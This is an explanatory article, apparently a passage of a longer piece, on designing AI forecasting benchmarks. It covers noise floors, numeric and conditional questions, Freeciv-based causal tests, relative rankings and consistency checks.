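Errors in the answer key make a test look harder without making it a better measure of skill. At the roughly 5% error rate of FutureSearch's automated system, a question with a true probability of 90% has an 86% chance of being recorded as Yes, which raises the lowest expected score from 0.09 to 0.12. A developer who saw scores stuck at 0.12 might wrongly think there was still room to improve.

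Obscure questions are most useful when good evidence exists but is hard to find, because agents that research better can then forecast better. If nobody has published anything relevant, better research does not help.

Very short horizons can also make forecasting a poor test of reasoning. Yang and colleagues exclude forecasts made within three hours of an event's resolution, because by then access to the latest news matters more than reasoning. A useful horizon is long enough to leave the outcome in doubt but short enough for evidence to matter, and its length will differ between a football match and a trade treaty.

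### More precise and numeric questions

Greater precision is a more promising way to add difficulty. Suppose two forecasters answer the UK growth question from the beginning, one expecting growth of 0.4% and the other 0.3%. Each forecaster's uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Suppose also that the first forecaster's probabilities are correct, and that the two differ in the same way over a long series of similar questions. The table shows how many questions the log score would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

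| Question | Correct forecast | Other forecast | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will growth exceed 0.6%? | 11% | 4% | about 520 |
| Will growth exceed 0.3%? | 60% | 40% | about 190 |
| How much will the economy grow? | Curve centred on 0.4% | Curve centred on 0.3% | about 125 |

Moving the threshold closer to the expected figure makes the outcome harder to predict and separates the forecasters better. Asking for the whole probability distribution separates them better still, because the score then depends on exactly where the result falls.

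Metaculus already does this on its numeric questions. At first, these questions left bots more room to improve, since the professionals led by more on them than on yes-or-no questions. By the spring of 2026, the bot team was slightly ahead, partly for technical reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute scheduled quantile questions to be added to ForecastBench in the fall of 2026. These questions ask for the value that the result has a given chance, such as 10%, of falling below.

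Numeric questions also have a noise floor, because even a perfect forecaster can't know where in the distribution the result will fall. But they extract more information from each event, so a test that uses them can rank systems for longer.

### Conditional and causal questions

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens. Alexander's example is how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Such questions are closer to what decision-makers want to know. He reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, about a year before his November 2026 post, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions.

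The experts consulted think AI is still worse than the top superforecasters at conditional questions, and they expect it to improve gradually. They would not guess how it compares with an average smart person, and a better measurement was still some months away. Liptay and colleagues also see conditional questions as a natural step after BTF-2, because they are harder and would show larger differences between the best agents.

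However, most conditional questions never get a score. If each condition has a 20% chance of being met, organisers have to void about four questions in five, so they need about 5,000 questions to get 1,000 results. They can also ask what happens if the condition is not met, so that one question in each pair resolves. But questions about what would happen under the unusual policies that decision-makers are curious about would still rarely get a score.

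A correct conditional forecast may also fail to show whether one event would cause the other. Alexander points out that a bad economy could help the Democrats win and then continue after the election. The chance of a bad economy given a Democratic victory would then be high, even if the victory did nothing to cause it. To find the causal effect, researchers would have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, but they can observe only what happened.

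According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a clone of the computer strategy game Civilization. Researchers can save a game and replay it many times to see the range of outcomes, or change one decision and measure its effect.

Replaying a Freeciv game many times from the same position would also let researchers measure a noise floor. A thousand replays would give the probability of an outcome to within about three percentage points. Researchers could then calculate how far each system was from the best possible score, which nobody can do for an election. It is uncertain how well results from a game carry over to real events, but researchers could at least use Freeciv to test whether systems find conditional and causal questions harder than ordinary ones when the true answers are known.

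### Rankings without an absolute level

Organisers can also avoid the problem of an unknown floor by scoring systems against one another, as Metaculus does.

A relative score always produces a ranking, even after a test has stopped measuring anything useful. If ten systems all gave forecasts within a percentage point or two of the true probability, one would still come first, and a different one would come first in the next round.

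Organisers can check whether a test is still difficult enough by seeing whether the ranking of models stays the same when the questions are resampled. FutureSearch resampled its 1,499 questions 10,000 times, and Gemini 3 Pro came first every time, while GPT-5 came second in 99.1% of the samples. With results this stable, the test was clearly not saturated for the five models it compared. But the top two were 0.015 apart in Brier score, and the list included older and smaller models. Today's leading models would be harder to rank, and resampling can't show whether the ranking would be the same in a period with different news.

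Relative scores are also a poor measure of progress, because they would not change if every system improved by the same amount. Metaculus addresses this by fixing GPT-4o's score at zero, which shows how much models have improved since GPT-4o but not how much more they could improve.

### Checking forecasts before the outcome

Researchers can test some properties of a forecast without waiting for the event. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposed asking a model related questions and checking whether its answers are consistent. For example, the probabilities it gives that women will and will not hold more than half of US Senate seats in 2035 should add up to 100%. Rewording a question about banana exports should not change the answer. A forecast of how many people will have climbed Mount Everest should never be lower for a later date.

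Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure the inconsistency of a system's forecasts using a version of the guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against them. Suppose a system gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance each of winning the same election. If it bet on these forecasts, it would pay 60 cents for a contract worth $1 if the Democrats win and 60 cents for one on the Republicans. Someone who sold it both would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, for a guaranteed profit of at least 20 cents.

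The researchers applied ten checks to eight language models without search tools, both with and without instructions to reason step by step. They then compared each system's inconsistency with its Brier score on two sets of resolved questions, one from Metaculus and Manifold and another that they generated from news articles. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent systems were also less accurate.

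| Check | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of A, times chance of B if A happens, equals chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chance of both A and B fits the separate chances | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Chances of A and not A add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Chance of A or B fits the separate chances | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check in the first row did best on the forecasting-site questions and almost as well as any other on the news questions. If a system gives a party a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of raising taxes if it wins, it should give a 20% chance to both happening. A system that always answers 50% fails this check, because it should answer 25% for both happening, but it passes the check for A and not A. This may be partly why the conditional check is more informative.

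The correlations are imprecise because they come from a small group of related models. Picking the best of ten checks also exaggerates how well that check would do next time. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so consistency may add little to what other tests already measure. Paleka and colleagues report that errors on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores on the two sets. The ten checks combined were only slightly more informative than the MMLU errors.

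Forecasts can be consistent with one another and still be wrong, for example when an agent has missed an important news story and bases them all on the same mistake. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks the system corrected for, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate. If developers started training agents to pass these checks, a good result would be even weaker evidence of forecasting skill.

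Consistency checks can also run out of difficulty, because a system can't do better than having no contradictions. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini failed more than half the time when checked for consistency between its probabilities for A and not A. De Neufville writes that current agents understand that probabilities must add up to 100%, although they sometimes still apply probability incorrectly. The simplest checks may therefore soon stop distinguishing between the best systems.

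Consistency checks are mainly useful for questions whose answers are years away. Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions that resolve by 2028 and built 3,000 checks from them, which researchers can run on any new system immediately. Once the outcomes are known, researchers can also test whether the systems that were more consistent in 2024 predicted them more accurately.
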